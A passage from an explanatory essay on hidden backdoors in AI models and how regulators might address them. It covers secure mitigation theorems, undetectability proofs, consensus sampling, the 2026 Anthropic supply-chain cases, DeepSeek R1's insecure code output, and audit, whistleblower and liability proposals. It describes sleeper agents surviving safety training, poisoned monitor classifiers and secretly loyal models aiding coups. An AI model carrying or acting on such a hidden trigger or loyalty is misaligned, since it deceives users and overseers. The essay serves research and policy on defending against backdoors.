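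Polynomials have this property. *Lecture 17* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes from an MIT course, describes the standard method for a polynomial of degree *d* in modular arithmetic. To find its value at one point, the user draws a random line through that point and asks the program for the values at *d* + 1 other points on the line. Only one polynomial of degree at most *d* fits those values, and it gives the value at the original point. If the program is wrong on at most 1/(3(*d* + 1)) of inputs, all *d* + 1 answers are right at least two-thirds of the time, so a majority vote over repeated runs works again.

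### What secure mitigation guarantees

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models. Their mitigator is a procedure that can query a suspect model and, if necessary, use correctly labeled random examples of the task. It is secure if, for every suspect model with an error rate of at most ε₀, it meets two conditions:

- Its output is practically the same as that of an ideal model, which depends only on the task and not on the suspect model.
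- Its error rate is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

It must also cost much less than training a new model, since otherwise the bank could simply do that.

Whatever Snoogle did, the bank would end up with practically the same classifier. That classifier would still make mistakes, but Snoogle would not have chosen them. The definition counts any malicious choice among accurate models as a backdoor, so it also covers a secret list of favored customers. Because the result is practically the same with or without a backdoor, the bank could not tell from it whether there was one.

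The paper proves that secure mitigation is possible for three classes of task.

The first class, Fourier-heavy functions, takes yes/no inputs. Any rule on such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of "yes" answers to certain questions is odd or even. The rule is Fourier-heavy if every weight is either zero or larger than some threshold, as in decision trees with few levels. The mitigator queries the suspect model to find out which parities have large weights, then estimates those weights from the bank's own examples. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so Snoogle cannot influence the result. But the theorem requires high accuracy, such as an error rate below about 1 in 37,000 for a form with 32 yes/no questions and a decision tree five levels deep.

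In a near-linear task, the right answer is close to a weighted sum of the *n* numbers in the input. Suppose Snoogle's model gives each applicant a credit score of this kind. The mitigator draws two random forms that lie on a straight line with the applicant's form, asks the model to score them, and extends the line through those scores to estimate the applicant's score. It repeats this many times and takes the median estimate. The model never sees the applicant's own form, so the secret digits cannot trigger the hidden behavior. But extending the line magnifies small errors by a factor of 20*n* in the basic version. With five fields, if the model is accurate to within one point on nearly all forms, the method guarantees a score only to within 100 points. A better version, which assumes that the noise in the true scores is not malicious, reduces the growth of the error to roughly *n*^0.9 and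 prevents the attacker from pushing scores systematically up or down.

Near-polynomial tasks work the same way, with *d* + 1 random forms on each line. The errors can grow by a factor of about (*nd*²)^*d*. For 100 inputs and degree 3, that is roughly 700 million, even before constant factors are included. The paper shows that very large growth is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

All three results also assume that the inputs are spread evenly over the possible values. Real loan applications are not, since far more people earn $50,000 than $5 million, so the theorems don't yet cover the bank's classifier.

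### Why the assumption concerns the task

A mitigator requires the suspect model to be accurate and the task to have the right structure. The bank can check accuracy itself, using a number of random examples proportional to 1/ε₀². It may have to assume the task has the right structure, but that structure depends on borrowers and loans, which Snoogle does not control. The bank assumes nothing about how Snoogle trained the model or what is in its weights.

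Mitigation requires some assumption about the task. If the right answer for one form were unrelated to the right answers for others, querying the model about random forms would reveal nothing about the right answer for the applicant's form. Goldwasser and colleagues show that mitigation would then need about as many examples and queries as learning the task from scratch needs examples.

### Judging a single input

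The game that Christiano and colleagues study, in which a defender with the complete model judges a single input, has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function from some class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the clean function on at most a share ε of inputs.
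4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

The trigger must be random because an attacker who knew it before choosing both functions could make it impossible to tell which was the original.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension, *V*. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the class is. The best achievable chance of winning is about

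1 − *c* · *V* · ε

where *c* is a constant, or one half if that is larger. With *V* = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defender fails roughly 0.1% of the time, ignoring the constant. If the backdoor affects one input in 1,000, the defender may do no better than guessing.

The defender wins by learning a new function from a random sample of the suspect's answers and checking what it predicts for the input in question. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no altered answers. The defender repeats this with new samples, and if most of the new functions give a different answer from the suspect's, the input is probably a trigger.

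This strategy can take exponential time. An efficient version exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient version for the class of all reasonably small circuits. In the proof, the clean function's answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker flips the answer on the trigger and obfuscates the resulting circuit. Even given the whole circuit and the trigger, an efficient defender can do barely better than guess the clean function's answer, because both answers look equally plausible.

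Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender who had the secret key used to build the function could easily recognize the trigger. Information about how a model was made can therefore help even when inspecting the finished model reveals nothing.

For decision trees, a defense can also need very little computation. A change that affects very few inputs needs a long chain of conditions, so the defender can check how far down the tree each input travels. If all inputs are equally likely, a tree with 1,000 endpoints sends at most about 0.1% of them to a depth of 20 or more, so an input that goes that deep is suspicious.

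In the bank's case, Snoogle picks its own triggers, so it is a stronger attacker than the one in this game. The impossibility result still applies, but the successful defenses may not. Secure mitigation allows the attacker to choose the input, but it requires a task with known structure.

### Smoothing and further training

Randomized smoothing needs less knowledge of the task. The bank adds a little random noise to many copies of a form, runs them all through the classifier and takes the most common answer. If a share *p* of the copies get that answer, no change to the form smaller than

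*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose the bank adds noise of $100 to the requested amount and the classifier refuses 98% of the copies. Then *R* is about $205, so Snoogle's extra $13.47 would achieve nothing.

Snoogle could respond with a larger change. The bank could then add more noise, but this would also blur real differences between applicants. Snoogle could instead make the classifier approve every form close to a favored customer's, including the noisy copies, with little effect on overall accuracy. Secure mitigation avoids the problem because it draws its questions from the whole range of possible forms.

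Fine-tuning on clean examples is easy to try on almost any model, but it comes with no such guarantee. Training changes the weights to reduce mistakes on its examples, and a dormant backdoor causes no mistakes on clean ones, so fine-tuning would damage the backdoor only by accident. Sleeper agents have kept their behavior through safety training, and the 2022 paper showed that a trainer can make a network resist standard further training altogether.

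### How far this extends to language models

Nobody has found a way to split a language request into random parts, as one can with a sum. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. It is hard to see how answers to random, unrelated requests could be combined into, say, the code for a login page. Rewording the request is closer to smoothing, and a backdoor triggered by the topic would still work.

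Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use several models instead. The user has *k* models and believes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. The procedure is:

1. Pick a model at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate how likely each of the *k* models was to write exactly that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest figures divided by the average of all *k*.
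4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After *R* failed rounds, give no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe, and a trigger makes the third write a particular piece of sabotaged code with 90% probability. If each safe model would write that code with probability one in a billion, the procedure accepts it about once in every 300 million times a model writes it. If the models instead give an answer probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4%, the procedure accepts it 83% of the time.

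Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe" and doesn't require anyone to detect unsafe behavior. To defeat this guarantee, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* of the *k* models. That is difficult for one dishonest developer but perhaps easier for someone who poisons public web pages, since several developers may train on the same pages.

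The main practical obstacle is that the safe models must often produce the same answer. The paper measures this by their overlap, which is 1 if they give every answer the same probability and 0 if they have no answers in common. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the procedure fails to answer at most 35% of the time after 10 rounds and at most 0.5% after 50. But the overlap between ordinary language models can shrink exponentially as answers get longer, so the procedure might almost never produce a long one. The paper's experiments use artificial distributions and images, not text. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues) finds that the method relies on frequent refusals and becomes highly vulnerable when someone maliciously manipulates the unsafe models.

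Other work suggests that mitigation may have an advantage over detection when a task has many acceptable answers, as most language tasks do. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies malicious inputs to honestly trained models. It proves that, for classifiers, a defense by detection exists exactly when a defense by mitigation does. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, it also proves that one specially constructed generative task can be defended by mitigation but not by detection.

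*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a reworked version, shows that a defender who does extra computation after seeing an input can sometimes withstand attacks that would defeat every fixed, published model trained with the same resources. These results also concern artificial tasks, and neither paper shows how to remove a planted backdoor from a language model.

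### What an inspector would check instead

If a secure mitigator existed for the bank's classifier, it would matter much less who had trained the model. Snoogle could keep its data, code and random numbers secret, because any sufficiently accurate model would lead to practically the same decisions. The inspector would not need the weights either, since the mitigators of Goldwasser and colleagues only query the model.

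The bank would have to show the inspector that it had measured the model's accuracy on examples Snoogle could not have tampered with, and that loan decisions have the structure the theorem assumes. If the mitigator corrects one answer at a time, the bank would also have to show that every application goes through the mitigator, because an employee who could bypass it could still use the backdoor. The mitigator could also contain a backdoor, but it is a short, ordinary program that an inspector can read line by line.

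## Whether undetectability defeats the case for disclosure

Nobody has a secure mitigator for ordinary loan applications or for language models, so regulators who worry about planted behavior still look to disclosure. A skeptic can use the theorems to argue that it will not help:

1. To every feasible test, some backdoored models look the same as clean ones, even if the test uses all the weights and training data.
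2. Disclosure gives an inspector nothing beyond the weights and data.
3. A rule can rule out planted behavior only if it lets someone tell backdoored models from clean ones.
4. Therefore, disclosure cannot rule out planted behavior.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrower than it sounds. Even if all three are true, disclosure might still expose many backdoors and discourage people from planting them.

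### How far the theorems reach

For an inspector who holds the weights, the proofs cover only special kinds of network, not ordinary large language models. The proofs also show only that undetectable backdoors are possible, not how common backdoors are.

The skeptic can reply that a rule meant to exclude backdoors has to work against the most capable attacker, who chooses the method. For language models, the skeptic can also rely on a weaker premise, that no test is known to catch every backdoor. The experiments support this premise, since inspectors missed some planted behaviors even in laboratory models. But it shows only that nobody yet knows how to rule out planted behavior by disclosure. A better scanner could change that, though it could not overturn a theorem whose hardness assumption holds.

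Goldwasser and colleagues take a harder line, calling their findings "decisive negative results" for current forms of accountability in outsourced training. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. This is sensible advice for a bank deciding how much to rely on Snoogle's work. But it includes no estimate of the risk, and a bank can't price a loan book or choose between two suppliers if the risk could be one in three or one in a million.

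### Evidence from outside the files

Current disclosure laws mostly give inspectors far less than they have under the second premise. A stricter rule could give them more by requiring verified records of the training process. For example, if Snoogle had to use a seed it did not control, it could not plant the Fourier-features backdoor.

The skeptic can answer that a developer who chooses both the design and the data, as makers of large language models do, can still put a backdoor into the declared procedure. The second premise is therefore false for some outsourced training but close to true for most models that regulators worry about.

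Inspectors can also look for evidence of what people did. A backdoor is useful only to someone who has the key, so somebody must store the key, and perhaps pass it on or sell it. Snoogle's messages, its payments from loan applicants or the testimony of one of its engineers could reveal a backdoor that inspectors cannot find in the weights. The theorems do not cover such evidence, because they assume an inspector who receives only files. But inspectors need investigative powers to get it, and a lone employee who keeps the key at home may leave little to find.

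### Deterrence without a perfect test

The third premise is true of a rule that certifies models as clean. But it does not account for mitigation, which does not require telling backdoored models from clean ones. Nor is it an objection to a rule that aims only to make backdoors rarer.

Suppose an attacker gains *G* from a backdoor that stays hidden, loses *L* if someone exposes it, and pays *C* to plant it. If the chance of exposure is *q*, the attack is worthwhile when

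(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* > *C*

A company might spend $100,000 to plant a backdoor that would earn it $10 million if undetected but lose it $50 million in fines and customers if caught. The attack becomes unprofitable on average once *q*, the chance of detection, exceeds about 17%. An inspection that catches only one backdoor in five would therefore deter this company, even though it would be useless for certifying that a model has no backdoor.

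If an intelligence service would lose only the equivalent of $1 million from exposure, *q* would have to reach 90% to deter it. It is also more likely to have cryptographers who can keep *q* low. Disclosure may therefore deter many ordinary cheats but do little about the attackers that governments fear most.

Disclosure can still make attackers' work harder. Someone who must hand over the training data has a reason to avoid obvious poisoned examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning is probably detectable, because statistical defenses can pick up its traces. Attackers then need methods that take more skill or that work only on certain kinds of model. Subtler poisoning, such as data that carries a hidden preference, weakens this argument but does not defeat it.

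Disclosure also supports liability. If a developer has signed a specific account of its training and an employee later reveals a backdoor, a court can compare the two. This works even if the backdoor can't be detected from the weights, but it depends on someone who knows about the backdoor coming forward.

### The argument for openness

Computer security researchers have argued about secrecy for much longer. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what AI can learn from them. They cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals the system. Security researchers now widely prefer to publish how a system works, invite others to attack it and fix the flaws they find. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on secrecy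 because it leaves flaws in place and gives people false confidence.

This is a good argument for letting many researchers examine a model. A regulator's staff will try the tests they know, and an outsider may try something else. But Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. A famous language model may attract that attention, but a regional bank's loan classifier probably won't.

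Fixing a published model is also harder than fixing most software. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developer privately and delay publication to allow time for a repair. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Kerckhoffs's principle also shows where openness stops helping. When someone plants a backdoor, the attacker is the one protecting a secret, and an undetectable backdoor meets Kerckhoffs's standard because it stays hidden from people who know everything except the key. Adding inspectors would not change this, since a thousand inspectors who pool their work are equivalent to one with a thousand times the computing time. That amount is still feasible, so their combined advantage is negligible too. More inspectors do help with backdoors that are merely hard to find, which may well be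 most backdoors.

### Why publishing cannot prove innocence

The same proofs work against honest developers. If no feasible test flags backdoored models more often than clean ones, no feasible test clears clean models more often either. In terms of odds,

odds of a backdoor after inspection = odds before × P(result, if backdoored) / P(result, if clean)

Unless a test result is extremely rare, it is almost exactly as likely from a model with an undetectable backdoor as from one without. Suppose a regulator starts with a 1% suspicion of one developer and a 30% suspicion of another, and fears only undetectable backdoors. If both developers publish everything and every test comes back clean, the regulator should keep its estimates at 1% and 30%, even if both developers are honest.

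The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. No developer can prove that its model contains no backdoor, so all developers fail if the burden is theirs. If the accuser must prove that there is a backdoor, a careful culprit goes free unless someone leaks the key or catches the backdoor in use. Either way, people decide based on what they already believe about the developer, such as its motives, its record and the government it answers to. The advice to assume that any untrusted party may have planted a backdoor does not specify who counts as untrusted.

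### The Pentagon and Anthropic

That question reached the US courts in 2026. Defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On March 3, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. He relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two separate courts.

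The government's reasoning came mainly from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Claude "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out much of the evidence, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) gives the company's case in the other court.

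| Point in dispute | The Pentagon's evidence | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Control after delivery | Michael's statement that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, a claim the government later dropped in California | Sworn statements that it has no back door or remote kill switch, cannot see the department's prompts and cannot change a delivered model |
| Hidden changes in new versions | The opacity of AI models, which could make a vendor's changes hard to detect | Tests of each new version by the department and cloud companies before use; the same opacity in all large language models |
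| Motive | Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, its public statements, and an executive's question about Claude's use in a military operation | Security clearances, praise from officials, and confirmation that it did not object to that use |

Anthropic also argued that a real saboteur would have signed the contract and stayed in the supply chain. This is a good answer to the idea that an open refusal suggests secret sabotage, because someone with a hidden backdoor has a strong reason to cooperate. The argument does not show that Claude has no backdoor, but nothing else Anthropic could have filed would have shown that either.

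In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation made under the narrower statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left "trust" as the only factor specific to Anthropic, and Lin found that the government had lost trust in the company largely because it had criticized the government's views. She also noted that the government had offered nothing to counter evidence that its own tests were good enough to find vulnerabilities.

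That finding was legally fair on the evidence before her, but it is technically doubtful. The testers gave Claude prompts that resembled real uses and compared its answers with baselines, and a competently made backdoor would pass such tests. The government could have cited the signature theorem to make this point. But the theorem also applies to models from the other vendors Hegseth said he could choose from, so it would not have justified singling out Anthropic.

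In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25 and left the other designation in place. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that the motive does not matter. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, and on occasions when those restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks. Lin's order describes one such incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic helped resolve the problem.

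The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block uses the department considered authorized, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. It did not find that Claude contained a backdoor. Anthropic had pointed out that it had no kill switch. The court replied that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each of them in training. Publishing the current Claude's weights could not have met this concern, which was about models that did not yet exist.

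Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of surrounding words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deceptive acts, not restrictions that a company states openly. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and fears that the government could use the law as leverage in contract talks. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

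At the May hearing, two of the appeals judges suggested that the supply-risk label could be justified simply because AI is unpredictable and the government doesn't trust the vendor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Every AI company's models are unpredictable, so on that view, too, which company the government excludes depends on which one it distrusts. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case page, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed it as ongoing in November.

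### Chinese open-weight models

Unlike Anthropic, several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, but American officials still distrust the models. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on a version of DeepSeek's R1 were about 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to hijack them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The results are evidence of poor security, but they do not suggest that anyone planted hidden behavior in the model.

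In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported behavior that looks more like a backdoor. R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of cases when prompts contained no politically sensitive terms. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. Even so, CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that the effect was an accidental result of training it to follow Chinese political rules. Because the weights were public, CrowdStrike could test the model without any filters on DeepSeek's service. This helped it find the fault but not determine whether anyone intended it.

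The developers' best evidence is the published model. A customer can run an open-weight model on its own computers with no internet connection, which is better reassurance against a remote kill switch than a sworn statement. Running the model offline does not protect against a hidden trigger, which could arrive in an ordinary document or a code comment. Even proof of a trigger might not show that the developer planted it, as Pliny the Liberator's tampering with R1 demonstrated.

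DeepSeek could disclose more than weights. It fixed the order of its arithmetic when training V4, so an inspector with the code, the data and enough chips might be able to repeat the training run. But an official who distrusts DeepSeek could still suspect the data or the training method.

An August 2026 D.C. Circuit decision, cited in Lin's order, gives some Chinese companies a right to answer accusations. The case concerned Hesai, a maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". Unless the matter is particularly urgent, the government must first notify the company, disclose the unclassified material it relies on and let the company respond. If the government claimed that a particular phrase made a DeepSeek model write insecure code, DeepSeek could run the phrase and publish the results, but it has no comparable way to answer a claim that some unknown phrase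 does so.

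## What rules could require instead

No developer can prove that its model is free of backdoors, but regulators can require developers to make narrower claims that someone can check. Shen and colleagues matched each goal of data transparency to the least disclosure needed to meet it, and the same method works for hidden behavior.

| Claim | Least evidence that would support it | What could still be wrong |
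|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate on ordinary inputs | A test on random real cases that the developer has never seen, with the same file and settings as in daily use | Rare faults, and any input prepared with a key |
| An inspector found no known kind of backdoor | The weights, a list of the scans, and each scan's miss rate on backdoors that someone other than its designer planted | Backdoors that those scans cannot detect |
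| This code and this data produced the model | Records that the developer committed to during training, plus random replays or a cryptographic proof | A harmful recipe, honestly followed |
| The trainer did not choose the randomness | A seed drawn after the developer committed to its code and data, and a check that the starting weights come from it | Everything else the trainer chose |
| The model has no planted behavior at all | None: unobtainable by inspection | |

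Someone who reads "inspected for backdoors" on a certificate will probably take it to mean the last claim, but the inspector has evidence only for the second. Rules could prevent this by prescribing the wording and requiring certificates to list the scans beside it.

The last row has an exception for very simple models. If a model is a list of fifteen scoring rules, a person can read all of it. A customer with a secure mitigator would not need the claim.

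### Training records and random seeds

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep an audit trail of training. For each step, the trail could include the weights before and after, the settings, the random seeds and the batch of data. Developers would also log every filter they apply to the data and note which model wrote any AI-written examples.

Saving a model's weights at every training step would create major storage bottlenecks. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. But a developer could save a full copy every 1,000 steps and only a 32-byte fingerprint of each of the others. The full copies would take 200 terabytes, or several times that if they included the other values needed to restart training. The fingerprints would take about 3 megabytes. An inspector could recompute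 a missing step from the last full copy, provided the developer's arithmetic is repeatable.

The records would be most useful after something has gone wrong. In Banerjee and Aarne's imagined attack on a coding assistant, the backdoor is discovered nine months after release, and companies have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell safe code from sabotaged code. With good records, investigators could at least find the first version trained on the poisoned data and clear the earlier ones. Developers should therefore have to keep the records even after everyone has stopped using the model. Developers will object that the records reveal their whole training method, but they can store the records on their own premises and hand over only fingerprints until an inspector needs to see more.

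Requiring seeds from outside the company, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, would add almost no expense and would stop a developer from training many models and delivering the most convenient one. Its main weakness is that it may otherwise achieve little for language models, since nobody has shown that someone could plant a backdoor in one through the random numbers alone. The rule would also have to cover restarts. Large training runs sometimes crash, and if every restart came with a fresh seed, a developer who disliked the first one could cause a crash to get another.

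### Access during training

An inspector who sees only the finished model may have nothing to compare it with. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers run black-box and white-box tests on every saved version, from pre-training onwards. The 2026 proposal *A research agenda for secret loyalties* gives another reason to start early: an attacker could split the poisoned data between pre-training and later training so that each stage looks harmless on its own. An inspector who followed the whole training run could at least examine the two sets of data together.

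A regulator could send its own staff or require outside auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would make large developers undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later substantial modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would not cover Snoogle's loan classifier, which would fall far below that threshold.

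Either approach needs scarce specialists and may delay training. The more serious objection is that inspectors may be untrustworthy. Someone who can change a model during training can plant a backdoor in it, and a government may want one. Lamerton and Roger cite a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, *AI-Enabled Coups*, which argues that models secretly loyal to the leaders of an institution could help a small group seize power. An inspector who answers to a government's leaders offers little protection against models secretly loyal to those leaders.

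Secrecy about the inspections makes this worse. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration reviews AI models under a framework it had not published by mid-October. Conner describes the arrangement as de facto licensing and writes that it was unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

Regulators could reduce the danger by giving inspectors a copy of the model to test but no way to change the original. They could also log what inspectors do. The European Commission can make developers switch off logging, but this removes a record of the inspectors' own actions. A third party could instead keep a sealed log that neither side can read or alter alone. For the most sensitive models, adding a second inspecting body that doesn't answer to the same minister would help more than adding staff to the first.

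### Insider safeguards

Separation of duties means nobody can complete a sensitive step alone. Banerjee and Aarne propose requiring several people to approve each release and each change to the datasets or data filters, with a log of who approved what. They also propose that staff sometimes insert known malicious examples into the data to check that the filters still catch them. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* proposes applying access controls to executives too, because an engineer may find it hard to refuse an exception for the head of the company.

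How strict such controls should be depends on the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that NIST write voluntary standards at three levels:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | 10 experienced people, up to $1 million |
| 2 | Many foreign intelligence agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
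| 3 | The most capable states, for a top priority | 1,000 people for several years, up to $1 billion |

They would start with the first level, because the other two need more research.

Banerjee and Aarne also want government teams to attack developers' defenses. They base the idea on a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team, using only publicly available tools, exposed serious weaknesses in American military networks. One team would try to break into a company's systems. Another would start with access and try to plant hidden behavior in test copies of the company's models. The second team's work could give regulators detection rates, which they now lack. If a company found 12 of 20 planted backdoors, the regulator would have a rough idea of how many similar attacks the company misses. Banerjee and Aarne don't know how to run such an exercise for poisoned pre-training data,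 because the poison would have to survive all the later training and could ruin a very expensive run.

The US defense act for the 2026 fiscal year makes some of this compulsory. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI that covers insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and to make contractors follow it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025) requires a department-wide policy with standards for testing, auditing and monitoring to protect AI systems from "unauthorized manipulation". Neither section uses the word "backdoor", and "unauthorized" leaves out changes ordered by a company's own leaders, the same gap as in SB 53.

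The Secretary must also weigh security requirements against how much they would slow AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect speed to get more weight, because Hegseth declared in a January memo that "speed wins". Banerjee and Aarne agree that many of their measures would slow developers' work. They also see a drawback in keeping teams from knowing each other's filters, because the few people who know the whole system gain power.

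The main objection to separation of duties is that it depends on what the approvers can detect. Two signatures on a dataset add little if neither person can tell subtly poisoned text from clean text, or if both take orders from the executive who wants the backdoor.

### Signed files and supply-chain records

A developer can sign a model file so that customers can check they received the approved version. The training certificate that Aguirre and Millet demonstrated is a kind of "AI bill of materials", a record of what went into a model. The US Army asked industry for information about such records in 2023. The UK government intended its voluntary security code to help create a global standard through ETSI, a European standards body.

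Banerjee and Aarne would also have operators check periodically that the model in use still matches the signed file. The check should cover the standing instructions an operator gives a language model, because someone who altered these could insert a trigger into every conversation without changing the weights.

All this takes little effort. A computer that reads a gigabyte a second can fingerprint a 2-terabyte file in just over half an hour. But a signature only identifies a file and doesn't show how the file behaves, so Snoogle could sign a backdoored classifier. The bill of materials may also have gaps if the company fine-tuned someone else's model.

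### Reports from people who know

Whistleblower protection, which California already has in part, is an inexpensive way to learn of backdoors that no scan can find. Legislators are also working on rules for reporting incidents. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) mentions a measure that would force developers to report safety incidents, and Basumallik and colleagues found that drafts of the next defense act include provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department. The kill-switch bill is in tension with the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation.

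Banerjee and Aarne propose a center where developers and security agencies would share details of attacks. Their proposal would also give companies explicit protection from antitrust law, since existing protection may not cover competitors who exchange information about data poisoning.

A rule aimed at planted behavior should count the discovery of any trigger for dangerous behavior as an incident that must be reported, without requiring proof of harm or intent. If a tester finds that a strange phrase makes a model write insecure code, other users need to know even if nobody has been harmed. Developers may fear a flood of reports, because ordinary models have many odd but harmless responses. Limiting the duty to behavior that would be dangerous if someone exploited it would keep the number down. A reporting rule would still not catch an insider who acts alone and tells nobody.

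### Liability without proof of a backdoor

A fine for planting a backdoor requires someone to find it and prove who put it there. Strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms whether or not it was at fault, requires neither. If thieves got into a bank through faulty code written by a model, the bank would have to prove its losses and where the code came from, but not whether the flaw was sabotage.

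Honest developers would also pay for accidents. Suppose a supplier charges $200,000 a year for a model and faces a 1% annual chance of a $5 million claim. The expected cost is $50,000 a year, or a quarter of its revenue from that customer. Most small companies couldn't pay such a claim without insurance. Insurers would have a reason to ask how carefully the company guards its training, though they couldn't detect a backdoor any better than anyone else.

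For free open-weight models, it makes more sense to hold the company that sells a service liable than the volunteers who published the weights. Strict liability also fails if the victim never notices the harm.

American criminal law may also have a gap. Banerjee and Aarne think the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But as far as they know, nobody has tested whether it covers employees who sabotage a model they were authorized to work on. Congress could remove the doubt by making it a crime to hide harmful behavior in a model that others will rely on.

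### Limits on what an unverified model may do

An organization can also limit the damage a backdoor could do, even if it doesn't know whether a model has one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring models in use, confining them to narrow tasks and running them in isolated environments. They also suggest buying from several developers, so that staff can use one company's model to check another's. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* also recommends several vendors and advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate.

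Such limits reduce the speed that made the model attractive. The main objection is that the monitor may be compromised too. The research agenda cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safeguard classifier. The classifier lost so little robustness that ordinary adversarial testing could miss the backdoor. A monitor the attacker could not have trained is safer, even if it is less capable.

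Rules also have to define which uses are high-stakes. The Defense Department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year within the department. They worry that this could exclude powerful systems that only a few people can use. The number of users is a poor measure of the stakes in civilian agencies as well, since 20 clerks using one model could screen a million people's claims. A better threshold would depend on what the model can do to the people affected.

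Some legislators would exclude models based on who made them. A bill described by ThePrint, an Indian news site, would bar US executive agencies from buying or using AI models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with some exemptions. A company could get off the bill's list by proving that no foreign adversary controls or influences it. That is hard to prove, but ownership records and contracts are at least relevant evidence. The ban would not protect against a dishonest employee at an American company or poisoned text on the public web.

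### Trade secrets and small developers

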